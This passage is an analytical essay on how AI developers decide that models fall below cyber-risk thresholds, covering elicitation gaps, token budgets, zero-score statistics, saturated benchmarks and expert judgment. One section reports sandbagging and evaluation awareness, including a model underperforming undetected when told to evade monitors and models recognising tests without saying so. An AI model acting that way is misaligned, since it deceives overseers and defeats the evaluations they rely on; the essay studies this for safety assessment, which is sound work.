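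OpenAI counted a crash only as a lead, because many crashes are useless to an attacker. For anything more, the model had to produce a reproducible result, and a separate system had to confirm that the flaw affected security. In its best runs, GPT-5.5 gained partial control, which meant it could read or change a program's memory or divert the program from its normal course. It never combined these steps into a complete exploit. OpenAI treated the test as evidence that GPT-5.5 was High but not Critical.

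This argument is stronger than pointing to a realism gap, because OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on the kind of task that the Critical threshold describes, building working zero-day exploits for hardened, real-world systems, and the model failed. Nobody has to guess how a score on an artificial puzzle would carry over to real targets. The model also had access to the source code, which made the task easier than attacking software whose code is secret, so its failure is stronger evidence. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra later built working exploits for a browser and the core of an operating system, so a model can succeed against such targets.

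How much the failure proves depends partly on the number of targets, which OpenAI did not publish. Critical requires exploits for "many" hardened systems, not all. If a Critical model could exploit half of all such systems, and its results on different systems were independent, it would fail on both of two targets 25% of the time, on all of five about 3% of the time, and on all of ten about 0.1% of the time. The failure would therefore be excellent evidence if there were ten targets, but would leave considerable doubt if there were two. The choice of targets also matters, because a model that fails on browsers, which are among the most closely studied programs, might succeed on critical systems that fewer people have examined.

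The tests were also limited in time. GPT-5.5 had days and a large computing budget, but a well-funded attacker might continue for months. OpenAI described all its results for the model as a lower bound and said that longer runs, among other things, might bring out more ability. Extra time would be most likely to matter in the runs that got furthest.

OpenAI also limited its claim to exploits that work "in standard configurations". Many organisations change the standard settings by turning on optional features or turning off protections that cause problems. The claim would still be true if GPT-5.5 had produced an exploit that worked only on such systems, and OpenAI did not say whether it had. The qualification is reasonable if the non-standard settings are rare or plainly unsafe, but not if critical systems commonly use them.

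VulnLMP also provides much less evidence about the other route to Critical, carrying out novel attack strategies against hardened targets. OpenAI argued that GPT-5.5 could not do this either because it was too weak at finding and exploiting new vulnerabilities, but a novel strategy need not use a new vulnerability. An attacker might combine stolen passwords, deceptive emails and known flaws in a new way. OpenAI had listed deceptive emails and adapting to opponents among the things its CTFs do not measure, and VulnLMP does not measure them either.

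In his review of the GPT-5.5 system card, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the model's rating of High rather than Critical. He thought it could handle well-defined tasks but could not plan and combine them as Mythos could. However, he was not confident that OpenAI's tests would reveal a new dangerous capability, especially if a model were unusually strong in one narrow area. He based his agreement partly on his general impression of the model and people's reactions to it.

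### Do the tests exaggerate the danger?

Some critics think even a realistic test would measure little of the danger. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that a risk assessment normally has three parts: identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating how much harm it will do. A test of ability identifies a hazard and covers part of the second step. It doesn't measure how much damage attackers would do or whether they would want to use the model, which depends on whether it saves them money, lets them attack more victims, requires little skill and helps them avoid detection.

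Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal money or passwords. Language models write such emails well, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. An industry group saw a steady rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishing, although they allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools.

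This is a good objection to treating a test score as a measure of risk, but how much it affects a below-threshold verdict depends on the threshold. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, so a model that no criminal wanted to use could still be High. Google's threshold is about "additional expected harm", which depends on what attackers choose to do. The objection also applies to low scores. If ability is a poor guide to risk, a model that fails a test might still be dangerous because it makes some simple but costly part of an attack cheaper. Lukošiūtė and Swanda were writing in early 2025, more than a year before a model first completed AISI's 32-step range, and their case study concerned chatbots that answer attackers' questions.

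More recent sceptics have focused on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered so capable that it first gave access to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence in June 2026. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests, yet its release had not led to a catastrophe. The startup AISLE claimed that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to show what Mythos could do. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than the AI tools he had already used.

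Epoch AI found that the sceptics were partly right. It distinguished between finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them, and the evidence for a jump in finding them was unclear. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found as many with the same budget.

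Epoch AI found a clear jump in exploit writing. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had looked equal partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and many of the tests were nearly saturated. Newer, harder tests showed a difference between them. One of these, ExploitBench, uses real flaws in a browser component with the standard protections switched on, so Mythos Preview's lead cannot be due entirely to unprotected targets.

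The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release is weak evidence that the tests overstate what models can do against real targets. Epoch AI was writing only seven weeks later, and OpenAI had released the model with extra safeguards against misuse. The curl result is better evidence, because curl is a real and very well-defended target. But Epoch AI explains this result by saying that earlier AI tools had already found most of curl's vulnerabilities. If so, Mythos Preview was a smaller advance than its publicity suggested, and older models were more capable than many people had thought. The result therefore gives little reassurance about the models that developers had judged to be below threshold.

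### A gap that never closes

No test is exactly like a real attack, so a developer can discount any score by naming something the test left out. If a model beats automatic defences, the developer can say that the test had no human defenders, and if it beats human defenders, the developer can say that they were not the best. Used this way, the argument can't be refuted by any test result. Vague thresholds make this easier. The Frontier Model Forum notes that several companies' thresholds refer to well-protected targets but that there is little agreement on what counts as good protection, so a developer could raise its standard for a "hardened" target each time a model beat one that met the old standard.

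The charge does not fit OpenAI's verdicts of February to April 2026 very well. OpenAI treated three models in a row as High despite the gaps, added a scenario with automatic defences, and tested GPT-5.5 on real software before judging it below Critical. Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's assessments felt like "coasting", but he was criticising its safety testing in general, not its use of this argument.

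A developer can show that it is not making excuses by stating in advance which condition missing from its tests matters, building a test that includes it, and saying what result would change its verdict. AISI has taken the first step and announced the second. In April it warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the most capable models, and said its future ranges would include active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

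## Whether failing a hard test shows inability

When a model fails a harder test, its developer can again argue that a dangerous model would have passed. This argument works only if the model had a fair chance of passing. A model may fail because testers did not get its best performance, stopped it too early or gave it too few attempts. It might also underperform deliberately because it recognises that it is being tested.

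### One model, two results

In November 2025, OpenAI and Irregular both tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It scored nearly three times as high as GPT-5 on OpenAI's professional CTFs, but Irregular found it similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker. Both models solved 17 of Irregular's 18 easy challenges. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 9 of the 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one.

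A difference of one hard challenge means little, and Irregular's challenges are not the same as OpenAI's CTFs. But the set-ups also differed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first model OpenAI had trained to use compaction, a method for continuing to work after the context window (the model's working memory) fills up. Hacking commands often print long logs that fill the window quickly. OpenAI let the model use up to ten windows, while Irregular had the software for compaction but too little time to experiment with it extensively. OpenAI acknowledged that fuller use might have produced higher scores.

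A month later Irregular tested GPT-5.2-Codex with automatic compaction, a very high reasoning setting and up to 1,000 turns per challenge. In each turn, the model typically issues a command and reads the result.

| Irregular's single-skill tests | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction | Not fully used | Switched on |
| Challenges | Easy, medium and hard | Medium and hard only |
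| Simulated network attacks | 37% | 79% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 41% | 80% |
| Evading detection | 43% | 49% |

The model, the set-up and the choice of challenges all changed between November and December, so the higher December scores do not prove that the November test missed half of what GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could do. The change of challenges probably does not explain the rise, because dropping the easy ones should have lowered the scores, unless Irregular happened to pick unusually easy challenges from the medium and hard sets.

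OpenAI's own tests help separate the effects of the model and the set-up, because OpenAI used compaction with both models. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on CVE-Bench, against 80% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and passed one fewer scenario on the cyber range. If the newer model was only slightly better, most of the jump in Irregular's scores probably came from better elicitation. However, scores on OpenAI's tests were closer to the maximum, which could have hidden some of the improvement. Irregular could have separated the two effects by rerunning GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with the December set-up, but OpenAI reported no such run.

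Compaction may not explain all of the improvement either. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, tried it with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and did not find a significant improvement. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found a slight overall improvement, but the model did worse in some settings. Neither tested hacking, where long logs make compaction especially useful. The extra turns and the higher reasoning setting may also have helped.

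The evasion scores hardly changed, then or later, even though GPT-5.5 reached 98% on Irregular's network attacks and 92% on its vulnerability challenges, as OpenAI reported in April 2026. A weakness that persists when testers improve the set-up is better evidence of a real limit than one that appears in a single test.

OpenAI based its November verdict mainly on CVE-Bench, which it had run with compaction, so the verdict did not depend on Irregular's low scores. But those scores gave weaker independent confirmation that the model was below High than they appeared to. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended that the company keep making sure outside testers could get the best performance from its models.

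### Better methods and fewer refusals

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) cites a larger elicitation gap on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 puzzles from a high-school competition. Published success rates had reached 40%, and another team raised this to 92% after five weeks of elicitation work. The paper recommends inviting many teams to try, so that a result does not depend on one team's assumptions.

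Attackers can try many methods too. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) examined five ways an attacker could improve an AI hacking agent, using a fairly small model that anyone can download. Simply allowing more attempts and rounds of interaction significantly raised the agent's scores on CTFs, although the gains shrank as attempts and rounds increased. Attackers can keep working on a model for as long as it remains available, while an outside tester may have only a couple of weeks with it before release, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

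A model can also fail a test by refusing to help. OpenAI counted refusals as successes in biology tests reported in its November system card. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused every question in one of these tests. In another, TroubleshootingBench, it scored 40% after this adjustment, above the warning mark of 36.4%. The card mentions no such adjustment for the hacking tests.

Counting refusals as successes is cautious, but it does not measure ability, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. Testers learn more from a version of the model that rarely refuses, because if it fails a hacking challenge, refusal is a much less likely explanation. OpenAI gave AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation such a version of GPT-5.5.

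### Stopping the model too early

Even with good tools, a model may fail because evaluators usually limit the number of tokens, turns or hours it can spend on a task. Until late 2025 this mattered less, because many models got stuck early and gained little from a larger budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes experiments in which AISI allowed models 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. On about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

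Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time AISI doubled the token budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add between five and six percentage points. At that rate, another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens. A low score at a small budget can therefore be badly misleading, but an attacker would need exponentially more tokens to keep raising the success rate.

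*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that all ten models tested on AISI's 71 CTFs were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step company network test, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The paper counts a model as improving if it gains at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens, which is a low bar. But the methods were simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of the same models.

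The two models that levelled off on The Last Ones did so for opposite reasons. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was already completing most of the attack, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at a low level even with more tokens. A flat, low curve like Sonnet 4.5's is much better evidence of inability than a single low score. Google did not publish such a curve for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored zero on Google's 13 multi-stage challenges, so readers cannot tell whether the model had stopped making progress or would have got further with more tokens.

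Fixed token budgets understate a model's ability most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) found that the tokens a model needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work would take billions. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a failure at 10 million would have shown almost nothing about whether a model could carry out the attack.

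AISI measures progress by estimating the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14. With the smaller budget, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks in AISI's collection, but not the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt.

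More tokens do not always help much. On two software-engineering benchmarks, raising the token budget beyond the largest in common use improved scores by only about 0.3 and 1.3 percentage points. AISI also warns that its samples were too small to give precise success rates. But one would expect more tokens to help with hacking, because a model can usually check whether an exploit worked and try something else if it didn't.

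Cost does little to justify small token budgets. With 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A few of Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100 per attempt. Even at that price, 75 attempts at each of 13 challenges would cost less than $100,000, which a large AI developer can easily afford.

AISI and Irregular suggest that testers decide when to stop by looking at the cost per success, which first falls as a larger budget produces more successes and then rises as more tokens go into attempts that won't succeed. Stopping where this cost is lowest makes sense for a threshold like Google's, which concerns how much a model reduces an attacker's costs. It is less suitable for OpenAI's Critical threshold, which a model could reach even if each exploit were expensive. OpenAI's days-long search for flaws with GPT-5.5 suited that threshold better,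 although the model's scores were still rising at the limits of AISI's tests.

### How much a score of zero rules out

A model can also fail by chance. If its success rate is p, it fails all n independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often calculate the highest p that would give this result at least 5% of the time, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Where testers used this number |
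|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | AISI's cyber ranges |
| 16 | 17% | OpenAI's cyber range |
| 75 | 3.9% | Google's tests of Gemini 3 Pro |
| 200 | 1.5% | Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash |

When a model fails every one of only a few attempts, that is weak evidence that it can't do the task. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a study of AI agents in live hacking contests, reports no successes in four attempts at one common type of database attack. It gives a range of 0% to 49% for the true success rate, using a slightly different formula.

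Ten attempts can also be too few to show that a model is unable to complete an attack. The published results for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones range from one to three successes in ten, all compatible with a true success rate of 20%. A model with that rate would fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time, and an evaluator might then wrongly conclude that it could not complete the attack.

It is similarly unclear whether a model that fails all 16 of OpenAI's trials is unable to succeed. In December 2025, GPT-5.2-Codex failed two range scenarios that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed, one involving theft from a financial company's network and the other a badly encrypted website. A model with a 10% chance of success on each trial would fail all 16 about 19% of the time, so luck could explain either failure. The newer model may also have been worse at these attacks. AISI found that newer models do worse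 than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

Google took more care over this problem by increasing the number of attempts for newer models so that it would notice rare successes. An appendix gives a figure of 75 attempts for Gemini 3 Pro. If this means 75 attempts at each of the 13 multi-stage challenges, the model failed all 975. Bad luck would then be a very poor explanation for its score of zero, and its average success rate across the set would probably be below 0.3%.

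But all 975 attempts would have had the same limits and tools. Repeating an attempt can rule out bad luck as the cause of failure, but not a step limit that is too low. If an attack takes 200 steps and the tester stops the model after 100, the model will fail every time. Google limited earlier Gemini models to 40 steps. It allowed Gemini 3 Pro more steps and gave it extra tools such as web search, but it did not publish the new limit.

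A low success rate may also be enough for an attacker who can retry in private. A model that succeeds 3.9% of the time would need about 26 attempts per success on average, or about $260 if each attempt cost $10.

Some failures result from faults in the test. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) points out that a model can complete nearly all of an exploit and still get no credit because it fails to submit the flag correctly. Google checked Gemini 3 Pro's tests for such errors. Its staff read samples of the transcripts, and an automated search looked for 12 kinds of failure, including broken tools and error messages from the test environment. These checks make a faulty test less likely, but they may not catch a model running out of steps, which can happen without any error.

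Google also allows a safety margin for the limits of its tests when it decides whether a model may have reached a CCL. It does not publish the size of the margin, which would have to be large to cover gaps like those AISI and Irregular found. A margin is especially hard to apply to a score of zero, because doubling or tripling zero still gives zero. Google could base the margin on how far the model got in each attack, or on how much further it got with a larger budget.

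### Models that recognise a test

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025, AISI reported that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted but that it had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), an article by the law firm CMS. In September 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in tests undetected when instructed to evade monitors. In general, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security rules.

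Models also often recognise tests without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that it knew in only 2.3% of interactions. A model that recognises a test will not necessarily underperform on it, but its good behaviour becomes harder to interpret, as Apollo Research found with GPT-5.5. The model scored 99.6% on a test that gave it a reason to score below 50%. But in about half of those runs it showed signs of suspecting that its behaviour was being tested, so it might have acted differently without that suspicion.

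None of this shows that a model hid its hacking ability before its developer judged it below threshold. The evidence on the models concerned is mixed but mostly reassuring. Apollo found raised rates of sandbagging by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on a few of its tasks, but METR did not think sandbagging had significantly affected its own results for that model. Google ran automated checks for sandbagging on Gemini 3 Pro in every risk area and found no examples. Its staff also read transcripts from the AI research and misalignment tests, where they found several signs that the model knew it was in an artificial environment. For hacking, Google described only the automated checks.

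A misleading failure is more likely to come from poor elicitation or a small budget than from sandbagging, because testers have repeatedly seen scores rise after correcting the first two. Sandbagging is harder to correct for, because extra attempts and tokens will not help if a model intends to fail, and checks that rely on reading its reasoning will miss any intention it does not write down.

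## Expert judgment when the tests no longer decide

When a model has passed the existing tests, and its failures on harder ones may be misleading, its developer still has to decide how dangerous it is. Employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic weigh scores, transcripts, reports from outside testers and their own experience of the model. Experts can consider things that a score leaves out, but outsiders who could recheck a score can rarely recheck an expert's impression.

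### Who makes the decision

In November 2025 OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed what OpenAI called "the totality of the evidence" on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The group concluded that the model did not meet the criteria for High and recommended against that classification. The evidence included OpenAI's three tests and the assessment by Irregular, which found that the model would give only limited assistance to a moderately skilled attacker.

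The group also asked for harder cyber tests and faster investment in safeguards, so it probably did not expect later models to stay below High for long. It suggested exploring whether OpenAI should consider routes to cyber harm besides the two in the Preparedness Framework's High threshold. If other routes exist, a model could be dangerous and still be below High.

The group's judgment agreed with the tests in this case, because the model had missed two of OpenAI's three marks. OpenAI later gave a High rating to GPT-5.3-Codex, which passed all three, so neither case is an example of the group clearing a model that had passed them all. OpenAI published no vote, dissent or level of confidence for the November decision either.

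Google DeepMind's security experts counted two hard challenges as solved even though Gemini 3 Pro had used unintended shortcuts on them. Without those two, the model would have solved 9 of the 12. That is still more than the 6 solved by the Gemini 2.5 models, and Google had already judged Gemini 2.5 Pro to be above the alert threshold, so counting them almost certainly did not affect the result. Readers can check this because Google published the count, the shortcuts and its reason for allowing them. It published much less about the larger judgment that Gemini 3 Pro's uplift was not "sufficient" for the CCL.

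Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes the company's procedure. One team tested the model and wrote a report, which a second team independently criticised. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive then read the report and the critique and decided which level of safeguards the model needed. They had written thresholds to compare the model with for biological weapons and AI research, but not for hacking.

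### Why Anthropic set no cyber threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its framework for catastrophic risks. In November 2025, Anthropic defined a catastrophe under this policy as a single incident that kills thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic was highly uncertain whether a cyberattack could do that much harm, and wrote that none had so far. It therefore made no commitment on cyberattacks in the policy, but promised to keep testing its models and to add safeguards in proportion to their abilities.

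OpenAI sets its bar for severe harm at about the same level as Anthropic does, yet it adopted two cyber thresholds. The companies also seem to disagree about whether any past incident has met that bar. OpenAI derived its rule for the High threshold from past incidents "involving severe harm", while Anthropic thought no past incident had been large enough to count. OpenAI may have used "severe harm" more loosely there than in its framework.

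Anthropic's reason for having no cyber threshold also depends on how much damage counts as catastrophic. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives a second definition of catastrophic risk, used to comply with regulations, that includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. Doubts about whether a cyberattack could cost hundreds of billions are not a good reason to have no threshold at $1 billion. Anthropic could also have defined a threshold by what a model can do, as OpenAI did, because capabilities are easier to test than the damage that might follow.

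Anthropic had a starting point in the two scenarios it studies: unskilled groups attacking poorly protected targets on a much larger scale, and states with few resources operating as well as the most advanced hacking groups. It labelled them with the numbers of its safety levels "for convenience" until November 2025, when it dropped the labels but kept the scenarios.

### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5

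Without a threshold, Anthropic used different evidence for each model.

| Model | Date | Anthropic's judgment | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | No catastrophically risky abilities | Gains were within expectation |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | More useful to attackers and defenders | Its own hacking exercises and threat intelligence |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Too capable for general release | Zero-days and exploits in real software |
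| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Stronger than Opus 4.8, weaker than Mythos 5 | Comparison on five tests |

Anthropic reported higher scores for Opus 4.5 and explained them as the expected effect of general progress in coding and long tasks. It did not say what result would have changed its verdict. Success on a network challenge, in which a model attacks several connected machines, might have been one such result, because Anthropic treats these challenges as key indicators of catastrophic risk and considers any success on them significant. Opus 4.5 was the first Claude model to solve one without help.

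Anthropic's network challenges were only of easy or medium difficulty, so solving one is far easier than causing a catastrophe. But this means the challenges could support a conclusion that the risk was low only while models were failing them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that the model solved 93% of the CyBench puzzles on a single attempt and all of them within 30 attempts. It also solved 45 of the 49 CTFs in the five categories for which Anthropic gave results. Anthropic concluded that it could "no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression" and relied instead on its own hacking exercises and on intelligence about real attackers. The model showed signs of some abilities that Anthropic had expected only later, but it failed many of the hardest tasks.

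Those failures are the main reassuring evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic did not describe the tasks. It also did not repeat its statement that the model had no catastrophically risky abilities. Although the model had crossed no threshold, the judgment led Anthropic to add faster detection of misuse and to warn that it might start blocking malicious traffic in real time.

Anthropic also overstated its results when it wrote that Opus 4.6 had saturated all its cyber tests. The model scored 66% on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks that involve reproducing known flaws in real software. Mythos Preview scored 83% two months later, so Opus 4.6 had not saturated that test.

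CyBench was even closer to saturation than Anthropic had realised. In April the company found that its grading had marked some correct answers as wrong. *Section 3*, a summary that reproduces the charts from the Mythos Preview card, gives corrected single-attempt scores of 100% for Opus 4.6 and 89% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic had reported 82% for Opus 4.5 in November and 79% in February. It ran a slightly different subset of the puzzles each time, which may explain part of the change.

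### Restricting Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview left less room for doubt. Anthropic reported that, with little human guidance, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and often developed working exploits for them. Anthropic began using the model internally on 24 February and announced on 7 April that it would not release it generally. Instead, it gave access to partners who maintain important software, and only for security work.

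Anthropic withheld its most capable model from the public, but stated in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. The company had adopted the third version of the policy in February and made a small update in April. The card's summary of catastrophic risks under the policy covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and Anthropic concluded that these risks remained low.

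Even here, the test results needed interpretation. In one test, a model starts from known crashes in the Firefox browser and must turn one into an attack that runs its own code. Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 72.4% of trials, according to *Section 3*, but almost every success used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws, the rate fell to 4.4%. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines hostile code. In a separate test by an outside evaluator, the model found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

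Anthropic gave more weight to the zero-days in real software than to these results, which alone could have supported an argument for a general release. This was sound, because a failure on one target does not negate a success on another.

The decision is weak evidence that Anthropic's judgment is reliable in general, because its experts had working exploits to examine. With Opus 4.5, they had to infer that the model lacked dangerous abilities from the fact that it had not shown any, which is much harder. Anthropic conceded that its assessments "increasingly rely on subjective judgments rather than easy-to-interpret empirical results". It described reports from its staff as inherently subjective and not necessarily reliable.

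### Opus 5 and the comparison with Mythos

By July, Anthropic could compare its new model, Claude Opus 5, with a weaker one (Opus 4.8) and a stronger one (Mythos 5). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 drops CyberGym as saturated and uses five other tests. The table shows results from four of them. Its last column places Opus 5 on a scale where Opus 4.8 is 0% and Mythos 5 is 100%.

| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Position of Opus 5 |
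|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full exploits of Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Open-source targets with any success (OSS-Fuzz) | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| Open-source targets fully exploited (OSS-Fuzz) | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Full Firefox exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| Multi-stage attacks (CyScenarioBench) | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. This fits the figures, but Opus 5 had closed from 31% to 99% of the gap with Mythos 5, depending on the test. An overall judgment requires deciding which of these abilities matters most to an attacker, and Anthropic did not explicitly weight the tests.

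AISI, however, tested an early version of Opus 5 on its cyber ranges and found it similar to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Opus 5 completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in 8 of 10 attempts. On a newer range with basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any previous model, although it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models.

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that he did not think the model belonged in the Mythos category, though he could see how AISI's tests had led it to put the model there. The disagreement mattered less because Anthropic gave Opus 5 nearly the same cyber safeguards as Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model. The main exception was that Anthropic let Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities, which it considered more useful to defenders.

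### When "slightly better than a safe model" stops being safe

Comparisons with earlier models can also support a verdict when the tests are uninformative. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed that Opus 4.5 was very likely below the danger levels Anthropic was considering, including those for hacking. But he would have been much less sure if he had read only the system card. He relied on continuity with earlier models, METR's measurements, the assumption that Opus 4.5 was not a big increase in scale, and some other assumptions that he found hard to spell out.

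The continuity argument has two premises:

1. The previous model was not dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.
2. The new model is only slightly more capable.
3. So the new model probably does not need stronger safeguards either.

For a single release, months of use by many people without serious harm can be good evidence for the first premise. However, that record covers the model together with its existing safeguards. Attackers also need time to learn what a model can do, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 within about three months of Opus 4.5.

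The second premise requires measuring the difference between two models, and a saturated test always makes that difference look small. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both got 100% on the corrected CyBench scores, so a developer using that test alone would have seen no improvement. On the Firefox test, counting partial successes, *Section 3* gives 15.2% for Opus 4.6 and 84% for Mythos Preview. The two models were one release apart, but Anthropic offered Opus 4.6 to everyone and withheld Mythos Preview. The continuity argument therefore can't replace saturated tests, because it needs an unsaturated test to show that the step was small.

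Developers can look for other signs of a jump, such as computing power or a change in training method, but outsiders often lack this information. One reply to Greenblatt suggested that Opus 4.5 might have had much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) than earlier Opus models. If so, his assumption of continuity would have been less justified than it seemed.

Anthropic tracks general progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. Leading up to Mythos Preview, the index rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic placed the start of the change. A forecast from the older trend would have underestimated the model. But the index measures general ability, so a model's hacking ability could jump without moving it much.

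Even small, well-measured steps eventually reach a threshold. Suppose a developer knows that one of its next ten releases will cross the threshold but has no idea which. The first has a 10% chance. If the first five are safe, the chance for the sixth is 20%, because only five possibilities remain. If the first eight are safe, the chance for the ninth is 50%. Under these assumptions, a long record of safe models makes the next one more likely to cross, because each release uses up some of the margin.

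Errors can also build up if a developer takes each previous verdict for granted. If every release has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold and nobody checks the earlier verdicts, the chance that the tenth model is above the threshold is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), even though each model was judged "no worse than the last one, with 95% confidence". Fresh evidence about the previous model prevents this, because the developer no longer has to rely on the earlier verdicts.

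A model that is only slightly more capable than its predecessor is not necessarily safe, because even a small increase could be enough to reach the risk threshold. A developer therefore needs to estimate both the increase in capability and the distance remaining to the threshold, and it cannot state that distance if it has not defined a threshold.

Comparison worked better for Opus 5 because Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos 5, to set an upper limit. If Mythos 5 is below some threshold and Opus 5 is weaker in every relevant way, Opus 5 must be below it too. Mowshowitz accepted this reasoning for thresholds that Mythos had not passed, provided someone had checked that the new model's lower price and higher speed did not change the conclusion. Opus 5 cost half as much as Fable 5. A slightly weaker model at half the price could help an attacker more, especially one who can retry in private.

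Mowshowitz rejected the same reasoning for biology. Anthropic had argued that Opus 5 was less dangerous than Mythos 5 partly because it wasted effort on checking its work and made its plans too elaborate. Mowshowitz replied that a competent user could correct both faults with better instructions and, because Opus 5 was cheaper, could afford more attempts. His objection could also apply to hacking, where Opus 5's weakness at writing exploits is reassuring only if skilled users cannot make up for it.

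The upper limit also moves. Anthropic later reported that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 met or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. If the company compares each new model only with the strongest one so far, the limit rises whenever a stronger model is released, while a fixed threshold would stay the same.

### Discretion and its critics

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6, given what it knew, but he considered the process to be breaking down and unlikely to give reliable answers for later models. As Claude passed one test after another, the company turned to staff surveys and the impressions of its leaders. He also found it unacceptable that Anthropic still had no cyber thresholds.

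His main example came from AI research, where Anthropic did have a threshold: a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could do this and reported that none believed it could. Five had at first given answers that suggested otherwise. When Anthropic contacted them, each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or was more pessimistic on reflection. These follow-ups may have corrected real misunderstandings, but an employer that questions only the people who gave the inconvenient answer is likely to bias the result in its own favor.

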